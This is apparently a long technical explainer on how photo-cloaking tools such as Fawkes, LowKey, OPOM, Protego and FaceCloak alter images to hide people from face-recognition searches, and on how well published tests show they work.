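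Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey against both approaches. They used FaceScrub photos. In each run, one person altered all of their stored photos, which were 70% of the total, and the rest of that person's photos served as unaltered probes. The researchers repeated this with 20 different people and averaged the error rates, which are also the protection rates:

| How the operator names a probe | Error rate for users who altered their photos |
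|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search | 73–77% |
| Classifier, with the extractor retrained as well | 73–77% |
| Linear classifier on a fixed extractor | at least 93% |

The nearest-neighbour error rate was about 8% for people who had not altered their photos. The altered photos therefore worked against all three systems, but nearest-neighbour search still identified the user correctly for roughly a quarter of the probes, compared with 7% or less for the linear classifier.

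Radiya-Dixit and colleagues attribute the gap to the linear classifier's lower capacity, meaning that it can represent only simple boundaries between people. The match condition suggests a more specific reason, which is that a search needs only one reference photo that has not moved far enough, whereas a linear classifier's weights are fitted to all the photos of a person together. If Alice has 20 photos and each has an independent 5% chance of staying too close to a given probe, at least one will stay too close 64% of the time. Real photos of one person are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how a small failure rate per photo can become a large one per search.

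The retrained extractor's error rate is harder to explain this way. Retraining can change the whole network, so the extractor can presumably learn features that the altered photos share with ordinary ones.

Tests on commercial services suggest the same. Shan and colleagues uploaded 50 altered photos of one of the researchers, then searched with 32 ordinary ones. The basic version of Fawkes protected all the probes on Azure Face but only 34% on Rekognition, which, unlike Azure, does not seem to train on uploaded photos. It protected none on Face++'s search service. But these services also use different extractors, which could explain the whole difference, and a stronger version of Fawkes protected every probe on all three. The comparison by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues is better evidence because it varies how the operator names a probe within one experimental set-up.

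### One clean photo

People rarely control every photo of themselves, since friends post pictures and employers put portraits on their websites. Suppose the operator finds one unaltered photo of Alice, at 25°, and adds it to her two altered ones at 150° and 160°.

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule identifies her correctly again, because the clean photo is 10° from her probe (a cosine of 0.985) and Dana's is 25° away. The altered photos are still in the gallery, but they don't affect this search.

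A vote among the three closest photos ends in a tie, because Alice's clean photo, Dana's and Bob's each get one vote. If the system discards Bob's photo for being below the threshold, Alice and Dana are still tied. A system that breaks ties by distance would return "Alice", but one that uses alphabetical order or chance would be right only by luck.

The system still misidentifies her if it averages her reference photos into one template. Photos at 25°, 150° and 160° give a template at about 125°, which is 110° from her probe, so the system returns "Dana". To undo the effect of the two altered photos, the operator would need five clean photos at 15°, the same angle as her probe. With four, the template would be 27° from the probe, and Dana, who is 25° away, would still be closer.

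The effect of leaked clean photos therefore depends on the matching rule. A 1-nearest-neighbour match depends on whether any clean photo is close enough to the probe, while an averaged template depends on the balance between clean and altered photos. Shan and colleagues suggest that users whose clean photos have leaked should post many more altered ones to outnumber them. This could work against an average or a trained classifier. It doesn't work against a 1-nearest-neighbour search, because another altered photo at 155° doesn't move the clean one at 25° any farther from the probe. It doesn't help against a vote either, because photos that far away aren't among the neighbours counted.

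Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that leaving just one of a user's photos unaltered sharply reduced the protection rate in a nearest-neighbour search. They concluded that one such photo was enough to break Fawkes and LowKey.

Evtimov and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested people acting alone, before they tested group protection. They took 19 people from a public data set, with 50 stored photos and 5 probes each, and computed the changes on the same extractor that the search used. When a person altered all 50 photos, the share of correct photos among the closest results fell to almost zero, and the person appeared in the 100 closest results only about 10% of the time. The search found people far more often when they altered only 75% of their photos, which left 12 or 13 unaltered.

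Shan and colleagues measured how leaked, unaltered photos weaken Fawkes's protection against a trained classifier. The user and the operator again shared an extractor. With FaceScrub photos, protection was complete when all of the user's photos were altered, but the protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% were unaltered. A single leaked photo affected the classifier less than it would a nearest-neighbour search, but a user with 50 photos would still lose most of the protection after about eight leaks.

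A clean photo restores a match only if it meets the same condition as any other reference, so a leaked photo taken in profile or ten years ago may be too far from a given probe to beat D. A sharp, frontal, recent portrait is the most damaging kind to leave online, and employers often publish such portraits.

Mixing clean and altered photos can also reveal the alteration. Shan and colleagues split each person's stored embeddings into two clusters and measured the distance between the cluster centres. For a user with both kinds of photo, this distance was three standard deviations above the average. An operator who relies on averaged templates could look for such people and store two templates for each, one of which would be close to the real face. Users can make the two clusters less obvious by choosing a landmark person at an average distance rather than the greatest distance. In the researchers'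 test, this brought the distance between clusters to within one standard deviation of the average and still gave complete protection.

### How many poisoned photos can a vote survive?

Voting does protect against some poisoning, and there is a simple proof of how much. Suppose that among the k closest photos, Alice has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂. Someone now changes, adds or removes one gallery photo. At most one photo among the k closest is replaced by another: a new photo may push out the farthest of them, or the next one in line may take the place of a photo that has gone. In the worst case, a vote for Alice becomes a vote for the runner-up, and her lead shrinks by two. After e poisoned photos,

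new lead ≥ (v₁ − v₂) − 2e

If Alice leads by more than 2e votes, she still wins with any e poisoned photos, whatever images or names they contain.

With k = 1 there is only one vote, so the lead is 1. A match is guaranteed to survive one poisoned photo only if its lead is more than 2, so one-neighbour matching has no such guarantee. Someone can always change the match by placing a photo with the wrong name right next to the probe.

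Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved the bound with ties taken into account. If the system always breaks ties in favour of the current winner, a lead of exactly 2e is also enough. They point out that a poisoned example corrupts only one vote in nearest-neighbour voting, whereas it can corrupt several in some rival defences that train many classifiers on parts of the data and let them vote. The same bound holds if every stored photo within a fixed distance gets a vote, much as in a face search that counts all the photos above its threshold.

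Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, found that an attacker who knows the probe in advance can overturn a correct vote by replacing a number of examples equal to half the lead, rounded up. The attacker does this by giving that many of the nearest examples the runner-up's label. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the number of replacements needed grew almost in proportion to k. With a large k, the system still read about 80% of the digits correctly when the attacker could replace 100 images for each one.

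*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) also covers the learning phase, in which the system tests its settings on the stored data. Poisoned examples can distort this phase as well as the vote. The method tries to prove that a result is safe or, if it can't, to find a specific change to the data that alters the result.

None of these certificates helps an operator when all of Alice's reference photos are poisoned, and a careful user alters all of them. If she has m photos in the gallery, her lead is at most m. A guarantee against e poisoned photos needs a lead of more than 2e, so it can only cover fewer than half of her photos.

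The published tests also use far more examples per label than a face gallery has. Jia and colleagues set k to 5,000 for two data sets with only ten labels each, one of digits and one of everyday objects. A smaller k gave higher accuracy on clean data, but the certified accuracy dropped faster as the number of poisoned examples grew. Setting k to 5,000 would not work for a person with 20 photos, because at least 4,980 of the votes would go to other people.

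Gao and colleagues found that removing examples was a much weaker attack on the digits than replacing or adding them. When an attacker removes one handwritten 7, the nearest remaining example is usually another 7. Altering a face photo so that its embedding moves far away has the same effect near the probe as deleting it. But Alice has only a few photos, and once they have all moved, the nearest match is Dana.

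### The other people in the gallery

The distance D is the smallest of many distances, so adding people to the gallery can lower it but never raise it. In the circle example, removing Dana raises D from 25° to 45°. A user in a crowded gallery therefore doesn't need to move their references as far.

Shan and colleagues trained classifiers on random groups of 2 to 10 public figures, one of whom had altered their photos. The protection rate was 68% with two people and over 99% with more than six. With only two names to choose from, the classifier has to return one of them even if the probe resembles neither person's stored photos, and sometimes the altered photos are closer.

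A match threshold would probably have changed the result for two people. Suppose the gallery contains only Alice's altered photos, at 150° and 160°, and a man's photo at 200°. Her probe at 15° is 135° from her nearest photo and 175° from his. Without a threshold, the system returns "Alice" even though the cosine is −0.707. With a threshold of 0.8, it returns no match. When a search uses a threshold, Alice avoids being identified if her references are farther away than at least one of D and t, so the system no longer names her just because nobody else is close to her probe. The other people in the gallery then mainly determine whether it returns a wrong name or none.

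The operator of a large gallery also has to set a stricter threshold, which lowers t along with D. Both changes make it harder to find people who haven't altered anything, so a fair test has to measure the error rate for those people in the same gallery.

When the operator reads a list of candidates instead of a single name, the user has to move their photos farther from the probe to stay hidden. Let Dₖ be the distance from the probe to the k-th closest photo of anybody else. Alice appears among the k closest photos if a is less than Dₖ, and Dₖ grows with k. On the circle, D₁ is 25°, D₂ is 45° and D₃ is 85°. Her altered photos are 135° away, so a list of three shows only Dana, Bob and Carla, but a list of four includes Alice. With millions of people in the gallery, the 50th closest photo may be only slightly farther away than the closest, so a longer list requires much less extra movement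 than it does on the circle.

Recent tests of altered photos try to reproduce these conditions. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) counts a user as protected only if none of their photos is among the n closest, and gives results for n = 1 and n = 5. One of its galleries mixes photos of 500 people with 10,000 photos of others, and another combines photos of 500 celebrities with 13,233 photos from LFW. These galleries are much denser than the groups of up to ten people in Fawkes's test, but still far smaller than a police database.

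Many other tests leave out the gallery. They compare an altered photo with the original, so r is zero and the new distance is s. A real system would compare the probe with different photos of the person. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, therefore re-scored altered photos of 142 celebrities against one to nine other photos of each, and counted an alteration as a success only if none of those other photos matched. They also reset the threshold for each matching rule and each number of photos.

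Their results depended on the matching rule. They mainly studied how much protection is lost when altered photos go through the usual face detection and alignment, which many earlier tests had skipped. With a standard way of computing the changes, the loss was 27.5 percentage points when the closest photo decided the match. Taking alignment into account while computing the changes reduced the loss to 1.2 points under that rule, but the loss was still 8.3 points when the system used the average score over all of a person's photos.

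## How do Fawkes, LowKey and later tools compute the altered photos?

Fawkes and LowKey both use gradients to search for pixel changes, but they move the embeddings in different directions and measure visible damage differently. Several later tools compute a single set of changes that a person can add to every photo.

### Fawkes: moving towards another person

Fawkes begins by choosing the landmark, the different-looking person whose embedding Alice's photos will approach. The software takes K random people from a public collection of labelled photos, runs their photos through the user's surrogate model g, and averages each person's embeddings into a centroid Cₖ. It then picks the person k for whom this quantity is largest:

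minₓ ‖g(x) − Cₖ‖

where x runs over all the photos Alice wants to post. The minimum is the distance from Cₖ to her closest photo, so the rule picks a person who is far from all of her photos. Suppose she has photos at 10°, 20° and 70° on the circle, and the candidates are at 190° and 230°. The first candidate is directly opposite one of her photos but only 120° from another. The second is at least 140° from all three, so Fawkes picks the second.

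Next, Fawkes pairs each photo x with a random photo x_T of the landmark person and looks for the pixel changes δ that

minimise ‖g(x_T) − g(x + δ)‖ subject to DSSIM(x, x + δ) < ρ

Shan and colleagues first wrote the problem as maximising the distance from the original photo. They chose to use a landmark instead because it gives the search a definite direction and avoids extreme embeddings that an operator could easily spot as anomalies. Since each photo has its own partner, each gets its own pattern of changes, which makes the patterns harder to detect and remove.

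DSSIM, short for structural dissimilarity, is a fixed formula for visible change, usually (1 − SSIM)/2. SSIM is a similarity score that compares two images window by window and averages the results. For a small window u of the original and the same window v of the altered photo,

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + c₁)(2σᵤᵥ + c₂) / [(μᵤ² + μᵥ² + c₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + c₂)]

where μ is average brightness, σ² is the variance, σᵤᵥ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical windows score 1. The score falls slowly when the brightness of a whole window changes and quickly when the pattern of light and dark changes.

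A limit on DSSIM allows larger changes in hair and other textured areas than on smooth skin. On a smooth patch of cheek with an average brightness of 100 out of 255 and a standard deviation of 5, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 gives a DSSIM of about 0.09 with the usual constants. In a beard, where brightness already has a standard deviation of about 30, the same noise gives only 0.007. Brightening the whole cheek patch by 10 gives about 0.002, roughly one-fortieth of the value for noise on the same patch.

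The usual budget ρ is 0.007 for the whole photo, which corresponds to an SSIM of 0.986. Shan and colleagues describe changes of this size as barely detectable in a full-size colour image.

Strict limits are awkward for gradient methods, so the software replaces the limit with a penalty:

minimise ‖g(x_T) − g(x + δ)‖ + λ·max(DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ρ, 0)

The penalty is zero within the budget, so only the embedding distance counts there. Any excess adds to the total, and a large λ ensures that this penalty outweighs the gain from exceeding the budget. Colour values must also stay between 0 and 255. Fawkes ensures this by writing them as rescaled outputs of the tanh function, which always lie between −1 and 1, and adjusting the function's input, which can be any number. In the experiments, this search took 1,000 steps per photo.

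The landmark person doesn't have to be in the operator's gallery, because Fawkes uses the landmark only to choose a direction. On the circle, Alice's probe would still have matched Dana even if the gallery had also held a landmark person at 155°. This helps users, who can't know whose photos an operator has collected. In their experiments, Shan and colleagues made sure the landmark was never someone the operator's model could identify.

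Changes computed on one extractor transferred poorly to another, moving the embeddings only slightly towards the landmark. The researchers therefore used adversarial training on their surrogate extractors, which means training them on altered images so that small pixel patterns affect them less. They generated these images with a 100-step gradient search and trained each extractor for ten more passes through the data.

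Photos altered using an adversarially trained surrogate are more likely to work on other extractors, because the surrogate's embeddings are harder to move. A pattern that exploits a quirk of one network has little effect on such a surrogate, so the search has to find changes with a broader effect. With these surrogates, the protection rate was at least 95% for every pair of extractors tested, although the operator in these tests used a trained classifier rather than nearest-neighbour matching.

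### LowKey: moving away from the original

LowKey has no landmark. It looks for an altered photo x′ whose embedding is as far as possible from that of the original x. For embeddings of length 1, its objective is to

maximise (1/2n) · Σᵢ [ ‖gᵢ(crop(x)) − gᵢ(crop(x′))‖² + ‖gᵢ(crop(x)) − gᵢ(crop(blur(x′)))‖² ] − α·LPIPS(x, x′)

The sum runs over n = 4 surrogate models, the 152-layer extractors from the transfer tests described earlier. Each model contributes two squared distances, one for the altered photo and one for a blurred copy of it, so dividing the sum by 2n gives their average.

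The crop function stands for the usual face detection, alignment and resizing. LowKey runs the whole photo through these steps at every stage of the search, and the gradient passes back through the resizing to the original pixels. The tool can therefore handle photos of any size, but Cherepanova and colleagues found very large ones harder to protect, since an unknown system's cropping and rescaling affect them more.

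Fine, noisy changes can move an embedding a long way, but an operator could remove many of them by blurring every photo before extracting embeddings. LowKey therefore requires the embedding of a blurred copy to move as well, which favours smoother, broader changes that also look slightly better. When the operator blurred the photos, rank-1 accuracy was between 13% and 23% without the blurred term and at most 1% with it. The term also lets the search start without random noise, because blurring an unaltered photo already changes its embedding slightly.

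LowKey uses LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead of DSSIM. LPIPS runs the original and altered photos through a network trained to recognise everyday objects and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. A higher score means a larger visible difference. LowKey computes LPIPS on the entire photo instead of the face crop, which prevents a visible box around the face.

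LowKey sets no fixed limit on how visible its changes can be, so it alters some photos more than others. The constant α sets the balance between protection and appearance, and protection is sensitive to α. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the photos look better, the share of probes for which Amazon Rekognition found the right person among its 50 closest matches rose from 2.4% to 17.2%.

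LowKey computes the altered photo using the gradient-sign steps described earlier, usually 50 of them. On full-size photos, a user can take fewer steps, which makes the picture look better but gives less protection.

### How the two compare

Later papers often confuse the two methods. *Protego* calls Fawkes untargeted, although the version that Shan and colleagues implemented moves embeddings towards a landmark. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective image changes, says that both tools move embeddings towards decoy identities, but LowKey's objective contains no decoy.

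The times and visible traces in this table come from Cherepanova and colleagues, who developed LowKey. They ran both tools on one graphics card, using the Fawkes developers' own code for Fawkes.

| | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of shift | Towards a chosen person's embedding | Away from the original, with no target |
| Assumed matching rule | Trained classifier | Nearest-neighbour search |
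| Surrogate models | One extractor, preferably adversarially trained | Four extractors at once |
| Visible change | DSSIM budget, usually 0.007 | LPIPS penalty, no fixed limit |
| Typical traces | Marks like moustaches, lines on the nose | Altered skin texture, spots |
| Time per photo | 54 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Photos the user alters | Future gallery photos | Future gallery photos |

The traces Fawkes leaves don't fit Shan and colleagues' description of its changes as barely detectable. Cherepanova and colleagues found the changes easy to see in practice, and report that a New York Times journalist who watched a demonstration agreed. The adversarially trained surrogate may explain this, since a network that ignores faint patterns may respond only to changes that people can also see. LowKey's changes are visible too, and Cherepanova and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool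 the best systems with invisible changes.

Besides objecting to the assumption that operators train a model on each person's photos, the LowKey paper criticises Shan and colleagues for testing Fawkes mostly on ordinary image classifiers instead of networks trained with face recognition losses. It adds that their gallery for the commercial services held only 50 images and that they counted only the top match. Fawkes also had no app or website, so users had to run its code themselves.

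Fawkes computes its changes without a classifier. It moves a photo's embedding on a surrogate model, which can also disrupt a nearest-neighbour search, so the objection about training concerns how Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes more than how it works. The small gallery and the focus on the top match are more serious problems, because they leave open how Fawkes would do against a large search system that returns a list of candidates. Fawkes drew wide interest even without an app. *AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded it nearly a million times soon after its release, though few use such tools regularly.

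### One mask for all of a person's photos

Half a minute or more of computing for every photo is a nuisance, and for every frame of a video it is hopeless. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, short for "one person one mask", proposed computing a single pattern of pixel changes, Δ, that a person can add to any photo of their face. The user supplies up to ten photos x₁, …, xₙ, and the software looks for the mask that will

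maximise Σᵢ D( g(xᵢ + Δ), H )

while changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. H is a region of embedding space that stands for the person, and D is the distance to the nearest point of that region. If the mask only had to move each photo away from its own original embedding, the photo might land near another of the person's photos. Moving it away from the whole region makes this less likely.

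Zhong and Deng tried three versions of H. All of them consist of weighted mixtures of the person's embeddings, with weights that add up to 1:

- The class centre gives every photo the same weight, so H is a single point.
- The convex hull allows any weights between 0 and 1.
- The affine hull allows any weights at all, including negative ones.

With two photos, these regions are the midpoint between the embeddings, the line segment joining them, and the infinite line through them. The convex hull worked best, but the choice of region changed the protection rate by only a few percentage points. The affine hull was too loose because it contains points that no photo of the person would produce.

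The search starts with a random mask. In each of 16 steps, it adds the mask to every photo, finds the point of H closest to each resulting embedding, and computes the gradient of the total distance. It then changes every value in the mask by one level in the direction that increases the distance, and keeps each value within 8 levels of zero. Changes that help with only one photo tend to add less to the total than changes that help with many, so the mask has a good chance of working on photos the search never used.

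Once a reusable mask exists, a user can protect a new photo by adding the mask to it. A user who has a server compute the mask also has to send photos only once. But if the mask leaks, anyone who obtains it could subtract it from all the photos that carry it. Fawkes and LowKey avoid this problem because they compute separate changes for each photo.

OPOM also differs from Fawkes and LowKey in which photos it alters. Zhong and Deng masked the probes and left the gallery clean, because they assumed the operator already had the person's original photos. For each search, the gallery held only one photo of that person, among more than 10,000 of other people. These tests measure whether someone who downloads Alice's new selfie can use it to find an old photo of her. A shop camera's picture of her would have no mask, so the tests don't cover whether the camera can identify her.

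On the circle, moving the probe can give a different result from moving the references. When Alice's references moved to 150° and 160°, her ordinary probe at 15° matched Dana. If her references stay at 10° and 20° and an altered probe lands at 150°, the closest photo is Carla's, 50° away, and the system returns no match at a threshold of 0.8. Alice's altered and unaltered photos are far apart in both cases, but the probe has different neighbours. In practice this may not matter much. *Protego* tested OPOM's masks on the probes alone and on the gallery alone, and they worked well both ways, but they failed when both the probes and the gallery were masked.

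Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCloak*, replaced the search with a trained network called a generator. It takes a photo and outputs a pattern of changes in a single pass. The user runs it on about ten photos and averages the outputs:

Δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ generator(xᵢ)

The generator produces a mask in 0.05 seconds, compared with 2.81 seconds for OPOM, and is small enough to run on the user's device, so photos don't have to leave the device to be masked.

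Most of the computation goes into training the generator, which happens once, on other people's photos. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 photos to produce a separate pattern for each. They then used 16 photos each of 3,000 people, averaged the patterns for each person, and tested that average on all of the person's photos. In both stages, they scored the patterns by how far the embeddings moved, how large the pixel changes were, and whether a second network, the discriminator, could tell the altered photos from originals. The discriminator discourages patterns that look artificial, even if they are small. Liu and colleagues also masked the probes instead of the gallery photos, and contrasted this with Fawkes and LowKey.

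### Newer designs

*Protego*, from 2025, deals with searches in which both sides carry masks. It breaks up the dense clusters described earlier by also pushing a person's altered photos away from one another. For a batch of altered photos, the method puts the dot products of all pairs of embeddings into a matrix and maximises the logarithm of its determinant. For two embeddings of length 1 at an angle θ, the determinant is

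1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

which is 1 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are identical. Two altered photos only 5° apart would have a determinant of 0.008, so the search gains a lot by separating them. A second term lowers the similarity between altered and original photos, and a third penalises visible change once the average DSSIM passes 0.025, over three times the usual Fawkes budget.

When both the probe and the person's gallery photos carried masks computed without the determinant term, the search found 78.5% of the gallery photos, more than the 71.7% it found with no protection. With the term, it found 18.1%.

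A flat mask suits a frontal face but can look like a ghostly second face when the head turns. *Protego* also addresses this problem. It stores the changes as a texture on a flattened map of the face, where each position always corresponds to the same feature, such as the tip of the nose. For each new photo, a network estimates the pose and expression, and the software bends the texture to fit. This takes 93 milliseconds on a fast graphics card.

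FaceCloak, the 2026 tool in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, needs just one photo. A generative model called Arc2Face takes the photo's ArcFace embedding and produces eight synthetic pictures of the same person with different poses, expressions, lighting and clothes. The tool then computes a reusable mask from these pictures. Masks computed from eight real photos worked slightly better against the surrogate, but there was no difference against other extractors.

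FaceCloak again uses a landmark. It finds the gallery images closest to and farthest from the user's photo, then looks for a mask that moves the synthetic pictures towards the farthest image and away from the closest. A real user doesn't have the operator's gallery, so they would presumably need a public collection instead, as in Fawkes.

FaceCloak also concentrates its changes where they should protect most. It allows larger changes in boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in areas with fine detail, where noise is harder to see. A third method learns during the search which pixels matter most. The boxes helped most, raising the average protection rate on one data set from 76.6% to 85.8%, while the other two methods together added one point. The larger limit is 32 levels per colour value, compared with 8 elsewhere. OPOM was limited to 8 everywhere, so comparisons between the two tools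 favour FaceCloak.

The FaceCloak paper presents the tool as a way to protect photos before people post them, which suggests that the gallery would contain altered photos. Its identification tests instead mask the probe and search a gallery that contains the person's other photos without masks.

AuraMask changes photos visibly. Lagogiannis and colleagues trained its networks to imitate popular Instagram filters while also moving the photo's embedding. Each network works on anyone's photos and takes one to three seconds. Training minimises the absolute value of the cosine between the embeddings of the original and filtered photos, which pushes them towards a right angle. LowKey's objective rewards movement until the two embeddings are exactly opposite. Moving past a right angle is generally unnecessary, because embeddings at a right angle are already far beyond any reasonable match threshold,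 and the extra movement may require more visible changes.

AuraMask measures appearance by comparing the altered photo with the ordinary filter's output. Lagogiannis and colleagues warn against relying only on a neural network for this comparison, because the network may respond to some of the same features as a face extractor. Changes that fool the extractor can then distort the network's score too. Lagogiannis and colleagues therefore add a fixed formula, either SSIM or the average squared pixel difference. LowKey may have the same problem because it uses only LPIPS.

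In the same study, 630 people rated how acceptable they found altered photos. LowKey's photos were the closest to the originals on the numerical measures, but among the least acceptable to the participants. A black-and-white filter called Moon changed the photos most, yet people rated it highest of all the altered versions. It was the only filter to score significantly higher than both Fawkes and LowKey in both rounds of the study. This is evidence that DSSIM and LPIPS are poor guides to what people will post, though the participants judged pictures of strangers rather than themselves.

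The people in the study also rated only filters trained against a single extractor, ArcFace, and these gave little protection against the other two extractors. A second set of filters, trained against two extractors, protected photos much better against a third, but nobody rated them.

Lagogiannis and colleagues considered someone who photographs a stranger and compares the picture with filtered profile photos, so the altered photos are in the gallery. They tested pairs of photos rather than gallery searches. Protection was weaker when both photos in a pair had the same filter, and using different filters on different photos preserved more of it.

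Other tools make changes that people could mistake for a choice of style, such as digital make-up, or confine their changes to one region, such as a pair of glasses. Zhang and colleagues note that simple noise removal is less likely to undo such changes, but the FaceCloak paper objects that the make-up is often obvious and won't suit people who don't wear any.

The tests of these tools therefore answer different questions, depending on which photos carried the changes:

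| Tool | What the user applies | Photos altered in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | New changes for each photo | Gallery |
| LowKey | New changes for each photo | Gallery |
| OPOM | One personal mask | Probes |
| AdvCloak | One personal mask | Probes |
| Protego | One personal texture, fitted to each photo | Gallery, probes, and both together |
| FaceCloak | One personal mask | Probes |
| AuraMask | A filter that works for anyone | One photo of a pair, and both |

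## How well have altered photos hidden people in tests?

The developers of Fawkes and LowKey each reported near-complete protection from their own tool, including on commercial services, but their results for Fawkes conflict. In 2020, Fawkes's developers found that it could hide a person completely on Microsoft's and Amazon's services. A year later, LowKey's developers found that both services still recognised Fawkes users in about three quarters of probes. Newer tests mostly use public extractors, and the few that include commercial services compare pairs of photos instead of searching a gallery.

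### Fawkes against trained classifiers

Shan and colleagues built four extractors by training two network architectures on each of two data sets, VGGFace2 (3.1 million photos of 8,631 people) and WebFace (475,000 photos of 10,575 people). To imitate an operator, they added a softmax layer, which outputs a probability for each known name, to an extractor and trained only that layer on the stored photos. These photos came from either PubFig, a set of 65 public figures, or FaceScrub. The resulting classifiers correctly identified 90–96% of unaltered photos.

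In each run, one person altered all their stored photos, and the researchers tested the classifier on that person's unaltered photos. When the user and the operator used the same extractor, the protection rate was 100% for all four extractors. The researchers also tried each adversarially trained surrogate against each of the operator's four extractors on both data sets. The protection rate was 100% in 27 of these 32 combinations, and the lowest rate was 95%. It was also 100% when the operator trained an entire network from scratch on WebFace with the user's altered photos included.

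These conditions favoured the user, because one photo whose embedding has barely moved weakens the protection less against a trained classifier than against a nearest-neighbour search. The test also considered only the top-ranked name, so a user who came second among 65 people counted as protected.

### One researcher's photos on three services

For a more realistic test, Shan and colleagues collected 82 high-quality photos of one co-author, with varied lighting, poses and expressions. They uploaded 50 as reference photos and kept 32 as probes. They ran the test with unaltered references, references altered using an ordinary surrogate, and references altered using an adversarially trained one. The table gives the protection rates.

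| Service in 2020 | Unaltered references | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A tool can get a perfect score on 32 probes without protecting people every time. Even if the probes were independent, a tool with a true protection rate of 91% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. All 32 probes also show the same face, so the test provides very little evidence about how protection varies from person to person.

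### LowKey's larger search

Cherepanova and colleagues picked 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub at random, altered all their gallery photos, and searched with unaltered probes. On Rekognition, the gallery also held the million distractor images. On Azure, it held only photos of the 530 known people, because that service trains on named individuals. For comparison, they also altered the same 100 people's photos with the Fawkes developers' own code, at its highest protection setting. The table shows how often the search found the right person, so lower figures mean better protection.

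| Search | Unaltered photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, rank 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Rekognition, rank 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure Face, rank 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes pushed the right person out of first place for about one probe in six, because a few of the million strangers were now closer to the probe. But the right person was nearly always still among the 50 closest images, which suggests that the altered photos' embeddings had moved only slightly.

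The pattern was the same on the researchers' own eight extractors. With Fawkes, rank-1 accuracy fell from about 96% to between 71% and 78%, while rank-50 accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. With LowKey, rank-1 accuracy was at most 0.6% and rank-50 accuracy at most 5.5%. But LowKey used four of those extractors as surrogates, so the commercial results are better evidence of transfer.

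### Why the results for Fawkes differ

The two studies differ in so many ways that no single cause is certain, but some explanations fit better than others.

Gallery size probably doesn't explain the difference, because adding strangers to a gallery makes it easier to hide from a ranked search. The million distractors should therefore have helped Fawkes, even though Cherepanova and colleagues criticised the Fawkes test for using a gallery of only 50 images. LowKey did slightly worse on UMDFaces, a data set of 367,000 photos, where rank-50 accuracy was as high as 15.1%, and its developers attributed this to the smaller gallery.

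The number of photos per user may have hurt Fawkes. FaceScrub averaged about 190 photos per person before the researchers removed near-duplicates, while the co-author had 50 reference photos. The more reference photos a person has, the more likely it is that at least one stays close to the probe.

The small gallery also affects what counted as protection. If it held only the co-author's photos, the service had nobody else to return, and a probe counted as protected whenever its score fell below the match threshold. The larger test used ranks instead. Suppose Alice's only reference has moved to 55° on the circle, her probe is at 15°, and the closest other person is Bob at 60°. Her reference is 40° from the probe, just beyond the 37° that a cosine threshold of 0.8 allows, so a search with that threshold returns no match. But she still ranks first, because Bob is 45° from the probe. A modest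 shift could therefore give complete protection in the first test and almost none in the second.

The matching rule explains less of the difference between the tests' results. Azure appears to train on uploaded photos and Rekognition to compare embeddings, yet Fawkes did about equally badly on both in the larger test. The number of candidates counted doesn't explain much either. Counting 50 candidates instead of one lowered Fawkes's protection rate on Rekognition from 22.5% to 5.1%, but the rate was 100% in the earlier test, which counted only the top match.

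The remaining possible explanations are the surrogate and the version of the tool. The co-author's best results came from photos made with one adversarially trained extractor, while LowKey's developers ran the public code. If the public code used a weaker surrogate, its changes would have transferred less well, and the Face++ results show that this effect can be large. In a later experiment by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, Fawkes and LowKey both hid users from 73–77% of probes in a nearest-neighbour search, which also suggests that the larger test doesn't settle how well every version of Fawkes works.

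LowKey's test is much closer than Fawkes's to a large face search, with 100 users instead of one, a million other photos, and a list of candidates like the one an investigator would read. The Fawkes test is more relevant to an automatic system that acts only on scores above a threshold, but one person's photos are too few to give a reliable rate even for such a system. Both studies tested the services as they were in 2020 and 2021, and the companies have had years since then to replace their extractors.

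### Full-size photos

LowKey's near-perfect results did not hold for full-size photos. Cherepanova and colleagues tested these separately, using 10 people who each had 20 probes and an average of 17 gallery photos, and varied the number of search steps.

| Gallery photos | Rekognition, rank 1 | Rekognition, rank 50 | Azure Face, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
| LowKey, 10 steps | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
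| LowKey, 30 steps | 20.5% | 36.5% | 12.7% |
| LowKey, 50 steps | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

Even when the photos were altered at full strength, Rekognition listed the right person among its 50 closest images for about a third of the probes, compared with 2.4% in the main test. Someone posting photos straight from a phone would probably get a result closer to a third, although that figure comes from only 10 people.

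Protection improved when the gallery held only five photos per person. Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy fell from 32.5% to 11%, and the researchers suggest that users change their profile pictures less often. Small probes, like those from a low-resolution security camera, also improved protection, lowering accuracy to 19%.

### Why resizing can undo the changes

In 2026, Parlayıcı and colleagues studied how resizing weakens altered photos. They read the evaluation code or papers of thirteen protection methods and found that most tests shrank the whole photo to the extractor's input size, or at best cropped a box around the face. Only the tests of TIP-IM, an older tool, aligned the face as real systems do.

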